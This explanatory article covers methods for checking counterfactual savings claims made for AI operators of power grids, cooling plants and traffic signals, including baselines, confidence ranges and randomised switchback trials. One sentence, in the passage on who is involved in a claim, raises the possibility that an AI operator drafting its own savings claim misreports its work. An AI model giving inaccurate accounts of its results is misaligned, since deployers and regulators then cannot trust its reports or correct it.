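# Verifying counterfactual benefit claims made by AI systems that manage complex infrastructure

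## What a claim of benefit asserts and why results alone cannot confirm it

AI systems now help run power grids, cooling plants, water networks and traffic signals, and the companies that install them report benefits such as lower fuel bills, shorter delays and avoided failures. Such a report is a counterfactual benefit claim, meaning it asserts that the outcome was better than it would have been without the AI. Meters and accounts record the actual outcome, but the outcome without the AI never happened, so someone has to estimate it. Verifying the claim therefore means judging the estimate as well as the measurement. Most of the methods for doing this come from statistics, energy auditing and the evaluation of public programmes, and they are older than the AI systems.

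### Two claims from September 2026

On 2 September 2026, Google Cloud hosted an online press roundtable with two American electric utilities that use its AI products. One of them, NextEra Energy, the parent of Florida Power & Light, presented Grid Composer, a platform for dispatch (deciding which power plants run, and how hard, each hour) and for scheduling plants' maintenance outages. Rich Argentieri, president of NextEra Analytics, said the tool had produced "over $20 million of savings to our customers" so far that year, according to Power Magazine's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*. That is roughly three dollars for each of the Florida utility's more than six million customer accounts.

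The magazine's account gives no formula or margin of error for NextEra's $20 million figure and mentions no outside check. The only hint of how NextEra arrived at it is a description of the platform, which combines plant readings, load data and generation profiles in a single model and compares manual dispatch decisions with an AI-optimised alternative. *Resilient, Reliable, Ready* (Smith, 2026), a post published the same day by Google Cloud's head of power and energy, describes the commercial version of the tool, Optos Composer, as lowering operating costs but does not mention the $20 million.

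The other utility, South Carolina's state-owned Santee Cooper, described future savings. It is adopting Google's WeatherNext 2 model to forecast the weather and, from that, its customers' demand. In the announcement by Google Cloud (2026), Santee Cooper's chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said that a more accurate forecast "could save millions of dollars a year"; Smith's post gives a target of up to $3 million. Neither document gives the basis for that target. Utility Dive quotes Wilson as saying that one degree of forecast error can shift the utility's power needs by about 100 megawatts, and that a shortfall could cost up to $100,000 an hour. That works out at $1,000 per megawatt-hour, an emergency price. At that price, avoiding one-degree errors for thirty hours a year would save the full $3 million. Utility Dive also asked what the new tools cost and got no immediate answer, so the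 net saving is unknown.

*From Data to Valves* (2026), a paper on an AI controller for a building's heating and cooling, shows that fuller disclosure is possible. It acknowledges at the start of its section on the baseline that "a building runs one control system at a time, so savings are counterfactual". It then gives the formula for the saving, explains that the model of normal energy use was trained only on data from days when the old control system was in charge, and lists the six families of model that the researchers tried. These details let readers dispute the researchers' choices, which they cannot yet do for NextEra's $20 million figure.

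The two utilities also show who is involved in a claim like this. The *AI operator* is the AI system that sets the controls, or that recommends settings which staff routinely apply. Grid Composer fits if dispatchers normally follow it. Santee Cooper's weather model is a marginal case, since people still decide what power to buy. The *deployer* is the utility, city or company that uses the AI operator and often passes on its claims. Where the AI operator drafts the claim itself, another concern is whether AI agents report their own work accurately. An *overseer* decides whether to believe the claim. One overseer for Florida Power & Light is the Florida Public Service Commission, which issues orders approving the costs that the utility projects it will recover from customers. The utility later files a "true-up" that compares actual costs with the projection. This is a useful control on billing,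 but it can't settle a claim about AI, because costs may fall below the projection just because gas got cheaper.

A *verifier* is a party other than the claimant that checks a claim for the overseer. Santee Cooper's board has already used an outside firm, Concentric (2026), to review management's financial analysis of proposed electricity rates. Neither Santee Cooper nor NextEra has named a verifier for its AI savings. This matters more at NextEra because it sells Optos to other utilities through Google Cloud's marketplace and, as NextEra Energy (2025) announced, is developing data-centre campuses jointly with Google. The companies that presented the $20 million figure on 2 September both had a product to sell, though the figure may well be right.

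### The outcome that nobody observes

Statisticians have a standard notation for this. Let Y be the outcome of interest, say the fuel cost of a grid in a given month. Y(1) is the cost if the AI operator runs the grid that month, and Y(0) is the cost in the same month, with the same weather and the same fuel prices, if some stated alternative runs it. These are the two *potential outcomes*. The effect of the AI is

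Y(1) − Y(0)

and, since Y is a cost here, a benefit appears as a negative number. In practice the grid runs one way or the other. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference": nobody can observe both values on the same unit, and so nobody can observe the effect. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course can't also spend that year on the old one.

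Using last year's cost as Y(0) is a basic mistake according to Imbens and Rubin in *Causality*, a draft textbook chapter. They treat a unit as an object at a particular time, so the same grid a year later is a different unit, and a before-and-after comparison does not define an effect. The comparison may still be evidence about an effect if there is good reason to think the two years were alike. The invented figures below show what happens when the years differ.

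| Month | Last year, before the AI | This year with the AI, Y(1) | This year without the AI, Y(0) | Change on last year | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 100 | 92 | 90 | −8 | +2 |
| July | 120 | 108 | 105 | −12 | +3 |
| August | 125 | 113 | 109 | −12 | +4 |
| September | 105 | 97 | 96 | −8 | +1 |

*Fuel cost in millions of dollars.*

Costs fell in every month, by $40 million in all, and a deployer could report that sum in good faith. But with a mild summer and cheap gas, the old dispatchers would have cut costs by $50 million, so the AI cost customers an extra $10 million. An accountant can fill in the first two columns of figures and the change between them, but we can fill in the Y(0) column only because the example is made up. Without that column, no one could see the harm. Costs can also rise under an AI operator that is doing good work, if the year is hot and gas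 is expensive, and an overseer who judges by results would switch it off.

Holland describes two general ways around the problem. His "scientific solution" assumes that the response to the old controller doesn't depend on when it is measured, and that running the old controller first doesn't affect the next measurement. These assumptions are reasonable for a light switch, but the second is often doubtful for infrastructure. Buildings store heat, reservoirs store water and batteries store charge, so one hour's control changes the conditions at the start of the next. His "statistical solution" estimates an average instead of the effect in a single case. If the AI runs on some days and the alternative on others, the first group of days gives information about the mean of Y(1), the second about the mean of Y(0), and the difference estimates the average effect. This estimate depends heavily on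 how the days are chosen, because an AI that runs only on easy days will appear to perform well.

Holland stresses that both solutions rest on assumptions that nobody can test directly. A verifier will therefore want to know the assumptions behind a savings figure as well as the data.

### Three ways to be wrong

A reported saving is normally a baseline minus a measurement, where the *baseline* is whatever number or model stands in for Y(0). Write b for the baseline and m for the measured cost. The reported saving is b − m, and the true saving is Y(0) − Y(1). Subtracting one from the other gives the error in the claim:

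[b − Y(0)] + [Y(1) − m]

In the hypothetical summer, the measurement was exact, but the baseline, last year's bill, was $50 million too high, so a $10 million loss was reported as a $40 million saving.

The second bracket gets less attention, perhaps because meters seem trustworthy, but accurate meters may still measure too little. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) examines trials in which a new controller runs the heating and cooling of a few zones in a large building. If those zones draw heat from neighbouring rooms in winter, their own energy use drops while the equipment next door works harder, and a trial that ignores this transfer can overstate its savings by a wide margin. Similarly, a dispatch schedule that puts off maintenance lowers this year's cost and may raise next year's, but a tally of "savings so far this year" leaves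 out the later increase.

NextEra's phrase about manual decisions allows a guess at its baseline. For each day, the company may subtract the modelled cost of the AI's plan from that of the plan human dispatchers would have used, then add up the differences. This would be better than a comparison with last year, since both plans face the same weather and fuel prices, but it would have weaknesses. Dispatchers who know that software will redo their plan have little reason to refine it. The recorded draft would also leave out the revisions they would have made during the day as conditions changed. And the same platform would both produce the AI's plan and evaluate it. Building a reliable baseline requires its own models and standards of fit.

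The third part of a claim that can be false is its attribution of the benefit to the AI. An exact Y(0) would in principle settle this, because it keeps everything the same except the AI. But real baselines usually describe the time before a project, and projects also bring new sensors, repaired valves, cleaner data and closer attention from managers. Argentieri said that generation, transmission and trading teams had rarely shared data before, and that putting them on one platform helped the company to avoid "suboptimal decisions". Some of the $20 million might therefore have come from pooling the data and giving it to conventional optimisation software, which utilities used for dispatch long before the current AI. Evaluators use the term *additionality* to mean that a benefit would not have occurred without the action credited with it. A second utility deciding whether to buy the AI should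 care which part of the project produced the benefit, even though the first company may not.

### Better than what?

Even with perfect data, "the effect of the AI" is undefined until someone specifies the alternative it is being compared with. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* gives the example that smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking, but can prevent it relative to smoking two packs. Imbens and Rubin add that a claim is vague when its alternative is vague. For example, saying that a woman got a good job because she went to college leaves open whether she would otherwise have joined the military or an artists' colony.

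An AI operator can be compared with at least three plausible alternatives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cooling plant uses 95 megawatt-hours a week under AI control. If the deployer turned the AI off tonight, the plant would go back to its *fallback controller*, the rules, older software or staff that take over in the AI's absence. In this plant the fallback is a set of rules that nobody has adjusted for five years, and the plant would use 105 megawatt-hours a week under them. It would use 97 if a good engineer spent a month improving the rules, and 93 with the best competing product on the market. The AI's weekly saving is therefore 10, 2 or minus 2 megawatt-hours, depending on the alternative.

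No single one of these figures is the true benefit, because each suits a different decision. A plant manager who wants to know what would be lost by switching the AI off tonight needs the 10. A board that wants to know whether it should have paid for AI or for an engineer needs the 2, and the last figure matters when the contract comes up for renewal. A figure computed for one decision can mislead when it is used to support another. Perversely, the saving measured against the first comparator also grows as the fallback gets worse. If a deployer stops maintaining its old controller, or lets its operators get out of practice, the AI's measured benefit will rise although the AI has not improved.

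NextEra's public statements show how much a savings figure can depend on the comparator. In March 2026 Florida Power & Light (2026) announced that its generating fleet had saved customers more than $1.2 billion in fuel during 2025, and attributed about $860 million of that to replacing old oil-burning plants with efficient gas ones. The implied alternative is a utility that never modernised. On an earnings call transcribed by MarketBeat, the chief executive, John Ketchum, said that low operating and maintenance costs, excluding fuel, save customers $3 billion every year "compared to the average utility". The $20 million measures a narrower effect, but it may be the most informative of the three figures because manual dispatch of the same fleet is much closer to what would have happened without the AI. An overseer should not add or rank such figures, because they are measured against different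 baselines.

### Recurring savings, single events and forecasts

Claims also differ in how much evidence can ever exist for them. Dispatch savings recur, with another decision and another cost each day, so Holland's statistical solution is available, and a saving too small to see in one week may be clear over a year. NextEra's claim is of this kind, so its missing method is easier to remedy. The company could publish daily figures or let a verifier see them.

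A claim that the AI prevented a blackout or a burst main concerns a single event, so there are no repeated cases to average over. The absence of a failure is also weak evidence, because the outcome would look the same if no failure had been coming. Checking such a claim takes different methods from checking a claim about average performance, and the answer is usually less certain.

When a saving is forecast, neither the cost with the AI nor the cost without it has been observed. Santee Cooper's $3 million is a target for a system that had yet to show results, and the words "up to" make it hard to refute because any smaller saving fits. Simulated savings, which make up much of the research record, are similar because a model supplies both costs. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, found that 18 of 28 studies of control methods had tested them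 only in simulation or by replaying recorded data, and that 18 percent had evidence from real infrastructure. Reported savings for cooling control ranged from roughly 7 to 27 percent. A deployer that quotes a figure from that range for its own plant is making a forecast, even if it describes the saving in the past tense.

Santee Cooper is nevertheless well placed to make its forecast checkable. Because a weather forecast doesn't change the weather, the utility could keep collecting its old forecasts alongside the new ones, record each day how much power it would have lined up under each, and calculate the difference in cost once the day is over. It would still have to guess how staff would have acted on the old forecast and what the spot market would have charged for a different purchase. And if most of the difference in cost comes from a few dozen freezing hours, one mild winter would provide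 very little evidence either way.

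## Measuring savings against an adjusted baseline

Santee Cooper can run its old weather forecast beside the new one, but a cooling plant obeys one controller at a time. Energy engineers met this problem long before AI, because many of them work under contracts that pay according to the energy saved. Their standard method is the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP). The Efficiency Valuation Organization's *IPMVP Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018) sets out the core of it, M&V being short for measurement and verification. The engineer calculates:

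savings = (baseline-period use, adjusted to current conditions) − (measured use)

The first term, the *adjusted baseline*, stands in for Y(0), the energy use without the project.

### From a 15 percent drop to a 5.6 percent saving

Suppose a cooling plant used 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in the year before an AI operator took over and 850 MWh in the year after. The raw saving is 15 percent. To adjust it, an engineer fits a model to the first year's records, usually by regression, which chooses the coefficients that keep the model's squared misses as small as possible. Say the result is

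annual use in MWh = 400 + 2 × cooling degree days

Cooling degree days measure how hot a period was. Each day adds the number of degrees by which its average temperature exceeded a set threshold, or zero if it didn't exceed it. The first year had 300 degree days, for which the model gives 1,000 MWh, matching actual use. The second year was milder, with 250, and the model predicts that the old controller would have used 900 MWh. Actual use was 850 MWh, so the saving is 50 MWh, or 5.6 percent of the adjusted baseline. The milder weather accounts for the other 100 MWh of the drop from the first year.

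*Routine adjustments* account for factors that are expected to vary, such as weather and load. A data centre's cooling plant uses more energy when the servers give off more heat, so the baseline model needs a term for that heat. The engineer should not adjust for anything the AI itself controls. If the old controller overcooled the building and the AI stopped doing so, a model that takes the amount of cooling delivered as an input will lower the baseline to match, and the calculation will omit a real saving.

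The Efficiency Valuation Organization says the baseline period should cover a full operating cycle, from highest use to lowest, and end just before the owner commits to the project. It also says the engineer should state the range of conditions over which the model is valid, since a model fitted to mild summers may be badly wrong in a heatwave.

Engineers can also restate both years under typical weather, which gives a "normalised" saving. Suppose the model of energy use in the AI's year is 400 + 1.8 × degree days, which matches the measured 850 MWh. In a typical year of 300 degree days, the old controller would use 1,000 MWh and the AI 940, a saving of 60 MWh. The deployer can truthfully report 50 for last year or 60 for a typical one, and the overseer needs to know which one it has been given. The deployer can't use either figure to forecast savings under the protocol's name, because savings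 adhere to the protocol only for periods that someone has measured.

### Changes the model does not know about

Static factors, in the protocol's terms, are features of a plant that normally stay the same, such as its floor area, equipment and number of shifts. If one of them changes, someone has to notice and calculate a *non-routine adjustment* separately. Suppose a tenant whose small server room had needed 30 MWh of cooling moved out early in the second year. The adjusted baseline falls to 870 MWh and the saving to 20 MWh, or 2.3 percent. A deployer has an incentive to look harder for changes that raise the baseline than for ones that lower it, and some sellers of energy savings have deliberately inflated baselines.

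The protocol also lets engineers adjust the baseline for equipment that was faulty or violated building codes, to estimate what the plant would have used after repairs. This can separate the AI's savings from those due to, say, a valve repaired during installation. It can also raise the baseline: if the old ventilation was too weak to be legal, the engineer may add the energy that adequate ventilation would have used. The AI's savings are then measured against a plant that never existed. That may be a fair comparison, but it uses a different counterfactual from the plant as it ran last year, and whoever reports the savings should disclose this.

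The four options in the protocol differ mainly in what the engineer measures:

| Option | What the engineer measures | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| A | The key parameter of the affected equipment, with estimates for the rest | New lighting: measured power, estimated hours |
| B | All the energy use of the affected equipment, or reliable proxies for it | A pump with its own meter |
| C | The whole facility, at the utility meter | A programme that touches many systems |
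| D | Enough data to calibrate a simulation, which supplies what is missing | A site with no meter in the baseline period |

Options B and C are the natural candidates for an AI that runs chillers. Option B's measurement boundary excludes energy effects elsewhere in the building, so the engineer has to estimate them or show that they are small. Option C includes those effects, but a 50 MWh saving is hard to detect in the meter data of a site that uses 20,000 MWh.

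The protocol's strongest protection is a written plan covering the baseline, the adjustments and the expected accuracy. Where a contract guarantees savings, the parties should agree on this plan before installation or as part of final contract approval. But the 2018 text offers no formal certification of individual plans, so an overseer can learn little from a deployer's statement that it "followed IPMVP" without seeing the plan.

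### How sure is the 50?

The 900 MWh is a prediction, and any error in it causes an equal error in the estimated saving. If its standard error is 36 MWh, the saving is 50 ± 36 MWh, or 14 to 86 MWh, which is 1.6 to 9.6 percent of the predicted baseline. That range should contain the true saving about two times in three. The 95 percent confidence range is about twice as wide, from −21 to 121 MWh, so the deployer cannot rule out that the AI wasted energy.

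An error of 36 MWh is 4 percent of the baseline but 72 percent of the saving. A small percentage error in the baseline becomes a large one in the saving whenever the saving is a small difference between two large numbers. If the AI had saved 360 MWh, the same model would have been accurate enough.

A simple calculation can also understate the error for a year by assuming that monthly errors are independent. If the model is typically off by 10.4 MWh a month and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error for the year is 10.4 × √12, or 36 MWh (ignoring uncertainty in the fitted coefficients). If every month's error is in the same direction, the total is 10.4 × 12, or 125 MWh. The protocol calls for statistics on both the scatter and the average bias of the model. However, these describe its fit to the old data, so they don't account for later changes, such as a tenant moving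 out.

### DeepMind's data-centre claims

The two best-known savings claims for an AI operator are about a decade old, and neither came with a calculation like this one. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind first built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. In *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) wrote that the system had cut cooling energy by "up to 40 percent", then made the different claim that it could "consistently achieve" a 40 percent reduction. Their evidence was a graph of one typical day of testing at a live data centre, which showed when the team turned the recommendations on and off.

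Comparing the plant's performance within the same day is better than comparing it with last year's. But Evans and Gao did not report the number of test days or sites, a correction for outside temperature or a margin of error, and they left the details to a future publication. The 40 percent saving applied only to cooling energy. They equated it to a 15 percent reduction in overhead, which is the electricity the site uses for anything other than computing. If overhead added 12 percent to the computers' own use, for example, the saving would be about 1.6 percent of the site's total electricity.

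By 2018 the AI was setting the controls itself. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) reported average savings of around 30 percent at multiple data centres, up from 12 percent at launch nine months earlier. They measured savings in kilowatts of power per ton of cooling, a standard industry ratio, against the "historical baseline before AI control".

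Dividing by the cooling delivered roughly adjusts for load but not for weather, and cooling takes less energy in cold weather. One of Google's operators praised the AI for using winter conditions to produce colder water. The ratio also doesn't penalise a plant for producing more cooling than the servers need. Gamble and Gao may have corrected for weather, but they didn't describe how, and they didn't say how many sites they had averaged or give dates for the baseline. Staff had been acting on the AI's recommendations since 2016, so the 30 percent might include the earlier saving or come on top of it. Gamble and Gao credited the improvement since launch to more training data, but they plotted it as a trailing twelve-month figure for a system that had been in place for "a matter of months".

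The 30 percent figure may still be right, and the engineers who ran the plants presumably knew far more than they published. DeepMind and the equipment company Trane later ran trials at two commercial sites in other buildings, with a fuller public method. The AI saved 9 and 13 percent compared with Trane's own tuned controllers, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026). Those trials used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. Rawat does not count Google's data-centre cooling as a confirmed use of that method unless a public primary source establishes that the controller used it. Outsiders therefore still lack some basic facts about both the controller and its baseline.

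### A weak opponent

A deployer can disclose every detail of a comparison and still have picked an opponent that was easy to beat. Aharoni (2026), in *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control*, shows how much this can matter. The study simulates about four square kilometres of central Tel Aviv, first with traffic lights on a fixed timetable and then with adaptive lights that respond to waiting vehicles. Each adaptive light has a maximum green, the longest it may favour one direction while traffic keeps arriving. Aharoni set that limit as a multiple of the green time in the fixed plan and measured the average time spent per trip, including time queuing to enter the network. These are the results for the heaviest traffic tested:

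| Control | Setting | Seconds per trip | Against the original fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 60 seconds of total green (original plan) | 1,397 | – |
| Fixed | 40 seconds of total green | 473 | 66.1% better |
| Fixed | 90 seconds of total green | 3,233 | 131.5% worse |
| Adaptive | Maximum green 1.25 × plan | 409 | 70.7% better |
| Adaptive | Maximum green 2 × plan | 2,198 | 57.4% worse |
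| Adaptive | Maximum green 3 × plan | 3,846 | 175.4% worse |

With the limit at twice the planned green, adaptive control was 57.4 percent worse than the fixed plan. Cutting the limit to 1.25 times the planned green made it 70.7 percent better than the same plan. Either result could have been reported with a reassuring margin of error, because its direction was the same in all ten simulated traffic patterns. A confidence interval accounts for random variation between traffic patterns, but not for the choice of settings.

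The fixed plan could also be improved. Shortening its total green time from 60 to 40 seconds cut the average trip to 473 seconds without any sensors. The best of these adaptive settings is only about 13.5 percent better than that plan. A city that carefully tuned its new system and compared it with a neglected timetable would report a 70.7 percent improvement, though it could have achieved most of that by reprogramming its timers.

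The percentages should not be applied far beyond this simulation, because its demand is synthetic and its cars lose almost no time in starting when the light turns green, which favours short greens. The simulation also removes vehicles that have stood still for 400 seconds. The shortest setting tested performed best in both series, so Aharoni found no optimum for either kind of control. The reversal is still a good reason for a verifier to ask who tuned the fallback controller, and when.

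### Projected savings and measured ones

Many savings figures are forecasts that an engineering model produces before any work starts. The Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest American programme for insulating and repairing poor households' homes, uses such a model to choose improvements. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) tested the model's predictions in Michigan.

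The researchers could not deny eligible families a federal benefit, so they randomised encouragement instead. They picked a quarter of about 34,000 households at random and sent canvassers to urge those families to apply and help them with the forms. This raised the share of homes that were weatherised from about 1 percent to about 6. Since chance decided who got the encouragement, a difference in energy use between the two groups should come from those extra 5 homes in every 100. If the encouraged group uses 1 percent less energy than the other group, the extra weatherised homes must be using about 20 percent less on average.

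Fowlie and colleagues found that efficiency work saved 17 million British thermal units a year per home, about 30 percent of the 56 million the engineering model had projected. The usual explanation for such a shortfall is that people turn up the thermostat when heating becomes cheaper. The researchers sent staff to measure temperatures in several hundred homes and found no significant difference, although their estimate of two-thirds of a degree warmer was imprecise. They valued the energy saved over the life of the work at about $2,350 per home, roughly half of what the work had cost.

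The efficiency industry quickly responded to the 2015 working paper. The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy's *Residential energy efficiency works* (2015) objected that the researchers had studied one programme in part of one state and drawn conclusions about home efficiency in general. It also argued that a burst of stimulus spending had distorted the programme in those years. Both objections fairly limit how far the result extends. Nadel, the council's director, added that the experiment had data on only 436 weatherised homes, which he considered too few for useful statistics. But when the researchers added a larger, non-randomised sample, they found a smaller saving of 8 to 10 percent, so the small sample is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

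Other critics disputed the costs. NRDC's *Two weeks on, a "WAP-up" on that E2e weatherization study* objected that the researchers had counted health and safety repairs, such as replacing a furnace that might leak carbon monoxide, as if they were meant to pay for themselves. That objection affects whether the programme was worth the money, but not the gap between 17 and 56. The Department of Energy noted that its own evaluation had also found savings of 10 to 20 percent, which supports the measurement more than the projection. OPAE's *The E2e Project Study of Five Michigan Weatherization Agencies During ARRA*, a reply from Ohio's weatherisation providers, treated it as a known "fact" that computer-based audits overstate savings "by a substantial margin". Part of the industry had therefore already conceded that this kind of model cannot stand in for a measurement.

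Michigan may be an extreme case. Allcott and Greenstone, in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Residential Energy Efficiency Programs*, found that two other home programmes delivered 68 percent of the predicted savings. Christensen, Francisco and Myers (2025) blame such shortfalls on biased models and poor work by contractors. A similar gap appeared in at least one trial of automated control. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2020), in *Do Smart Technologies Deliver*, gave smart thermostats to randomly chosen households, and the results did not match the savings that sellers had advertised based on engineering models.

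Schools did better than the Michigan homes, though the measured savings depend on the baseline. *Machine Learning from Schools about Energy Efficiency* (Burlig, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) analyses hourly electricity records from 1,931 Californian schools, 911 of which had new lighting, air conditioning or other upgrades. Ordinary regressions gave savings of between 12 and 86 percent of what engineers had expected, depending on which variables the researchers included and how they treated outliers. The researchers then used machine learning to build a separate model of each school from its records before the upgrade, and used that model to predict the school's later consumption. This is an adjusted baseline much like the protocol's, but the researchers also made predictions for schools that had no upgrade, so that anything that shifted consumption everywhere would show up there and not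 be mistaken for a saving.

The range narrowed to between 52 and 98 percent, with a central estimate of 60. An early working paper by Burlig and colleagues had put the figure at 24 percent, and another version had put it at 78. These were careful academics with no product to sell, who worked from millions of meter readings and published their alternatives. If a deployer publishes only one baseline, an overseer cannot tell whether a different reasonable model would have halved the saving.

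## Switching the AI on and off at random

A deployer can avoid much of this dependence on a model by occasionally switching back to the fallback controller. In a *switchback*, the AI operator runs the whole system in some periods and the fallback controller runs it in others, ideally with the periods assigned at random. Agricultural researchers in the 1930s used the idea to compare diets, feeding the same dairy cows each diet in turn because cows differ so much from one another. Ride-hailing and delivery companies now test prices and dispatch rules this way. The method suits a cooling plant, where changing the controller may take only a software command.

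*Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* compares random switching with the before-and-after method on two years of hourly energy records from 639 buildings. The researchers added a simulated change of control, so they knew the true saving. Random switching typically took 36 weeks instead of 104, and its estimates were more accurate by a median of 74 percent. It was also less affected by changes in occupancy midway. If a tenant moves out, energy use falls afterwards on both the AI's days and the fallback's days, so the comparison needs no non-routine adjustment. A simulated change can't show how real equipment responds to frequent handovers, but the Center for the Built Environment's *Novel M&V* (2024) describes a randomised trial of a software company's controls in a real Chicago building.

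### From coin toss to p-value

The experimenter chooses a period length, then flips a fair coin for each period to decide which controller runs. For a cooling plant, a day is a natural choice because every period then contains a morning, an afternoon and a night. The order is random because simple alternation can coincide with the system's own cycles. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of a company that alternates between two treatments every hour. The hour from 8 to 9 in the morning then always gets the same treatment, and the company can mistake the morning peak for a treatment effect.

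After each switch, the analyst discards data from the first few hours, called the *burn-in*, because the previous controller's decisions still affect the plant. The estimated saving is average energy use in the remaining fallback hours minus average energy use in the remaining AI hours.

To test whether luck could explain the difference, the analyst assumes that each day's energy use would have been the same under either controller. The analyst then keeps the recorded energy use, draws thousands of other schedules with the same coin, and calculates the difference that each would have produced. If 2 percent of them produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.02. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, recommend this test because it needs no model of the weather or anything else that affects the outcome.

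The test needs enough coin tosses. Four tosses allow only 16 schedules, so even the most favourable result cannot have a p-value below 1 in 16. Frequent meter readings don't help, because they don't add tosses. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) describes a fare experiment with 20,000 ride requests but only 20 independent assignments, one for each block.

Switching everything at once also deals with spillover between sites. Bojinov and colleagues point out that if a ride-hailing company gives new fares to half its drivers, the other half will behave differently too, making the comparison misleading. Small trials of heating controls have the same problem when the test rooms draw heat from their neighbours. In a switchback, all the connected rooms, pumps or junctions run under the same controller at any moment, so the total measured includes their effects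 on each other. It can still miss effects outside the system, such as traffic that new signal timings push into the next district.

A deployer with several unconnected plants can improve the test further by staggering when each plant uses the AI. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025) proposes schedules in which a fixed share of units receives the treatment, here the AI, in every period, and each unit receives it equally often. A heatwave across the region would then affect the AI plants and the fallback plants on the same days. In tests on online shopping data, these balanced schedules gave much more precise estimates than assigning each unit by independent coin tosses.

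### What one controller leaves for the next

The effects of one period's control can last into the next, and this *carryover* can bias a switchback in either direction. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) gives the example of alternating between a dispatcher that keeps drivers well spread out and a greedy one that always sends the nearest car. Just after a switch, the greedy dispatcher does unusually well because the drivers are still well spread out, while the better dispatcher starts with drivers in bad positions, so a simple comparison understates the better dispatcher's benefit. Likewise, an AI that cools a building in advance could make the fallback look good the next morning, while one that leaves the building warm could make the fallback look bad.

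Bojinov and colleagues assume that carryover lasts at most a fixed time and count an outcome only if the same controller has been running for that long. Tossing a coin often to choose the controller leaves few such outcomes, while tossing it rarely gives few independent comparisons. They found that the worst-case error is smallest when a fair coin is tossed about once per carryover time, with the first and last blocks twice as long as the others. If carryover lasts two hours, the coin should be tossed every two hours, whether the meter records every half-hour or every hour.

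Carryover in real equipment may fade gradually and never quite reach zero, as heat leaks slowly out of a concrete floor. Hu and Wager analyse this case, with an effect that shrinks by a constant fraction per hour. For a trial of T periods they find:

- The error of a standard switchback without burn-in shrinks no faster than T^(−1/3), so halving it takes a trial eight times as long. Without carryover the rate would be T^(−1/2), and halving the error would take four times as long.
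- With a suitable burn-in the error shrinks as log(T)^(1/2) T^(−1/2). By this formula, halving the error of a 90-period trial takes about five and a half times as long, and the factor falls towards four as trials grow.

The faster rate holds only if the AI saves about as much in the discarded hours as in the hours kept, which may be false if every handover comes at midnight. Hu and Wager therefore offer a correction that uses blocks with no handover. About half the time, the coin picks the same controller for two blocks in a row, so no switch distorts the early hours of the second block. The analyst keeps those hours and gives them double weight, to stand in for the early hours discarded from other blocks.

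The experimenter has to judge the length of the carryover from knowledge of the plant, because no formula can supply it. Liu and Zhong check a proposed cut-off by testing whether an earlier assignment still affects outcomes after it. They start with the shortest cut-off, reject it as too short if it fails, and try longer ones until one passes. A cut-off that passes may still be too short, because a small trial can miss a real effect. Liu and Zhong also warn against using the same data to choose the cut-off and test the saving.

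Hu improves the schedule by varying the length of each run at random, with a switch unlikely until the carryover has faded and much more likely afterwards. In long trials, this cuts the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32 percent compared with tossing a coin at fixed intervals.

These refinements matter because a precise estimate of the wrong quantity can be worse than a rough one. In *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments*, Pankratev (2026) simulated carryover strong enough to make a beneficial change look harmful, or the reverse. The most precise of four statistical methods gave a statistically significant result in the wrong direction in 38 percent of runs, compared with 11 percent for a plain comparison of averages. Pankratev chose the strength of the carryover for illustration, but cites an analysis of 890 effect curves from real ride-hailing experiments,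 68 percent of which changed sign as the treatment continued.

### The chiller trials

DeepMind and Google ran switchback trials with Trane on a fixed schedule instead of a random one. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at two sites, a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI, called BCOOLER, ran each plant on alternate days for about three months, and Trane's rule-based controller ran it on the other days. Every five minutes BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose up to 12 settings, such as the target temperature of the chilled water. The building's own management system checked each choice for safety before passing it to the equipment.

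The researchers dropped the first two hours after every handover. They sorted the remaining hours into bins by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers only within the same bin, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each bin. The AI used 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less in the commercial building, and it kept within the comfort limits about as often as the rule-based controller did. Preparing the sites had included tuning the rules, so Luo and colleagues infer that the AI would save more at an average plant, which is plausible but wasn't measured in the trials.

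Daily alternation is safer than hourly alternation because a week has an odd number of days, so the AI and the rules each control a given weekday every other week. But everyone could predict the schedule, and because it was not random, a re-randomisation test is not possible. Luo and colleagues report the two savings without a margin of error. Two hours is probably long enough for water flows to settle, though a large building's walls and floors can hold heat for longer.

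The savings of 9 and 13 percent are not annual figures. The trials ran as the weather changed between warm and cool, and the AI saved most in cool weather at low load and least when the equipment was near full capacity. Luo and colleagues saw the changing weather as a strength because it tested the AI in varied conditions. The savings also grew over time. The researchers suggest that the AI learned from more data, that engineers fixed its software or that autumn weather left more room for improvement, but they couldn't separate these causes. All of the researchers worked for one of the three companies involved.

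### Live trials since then

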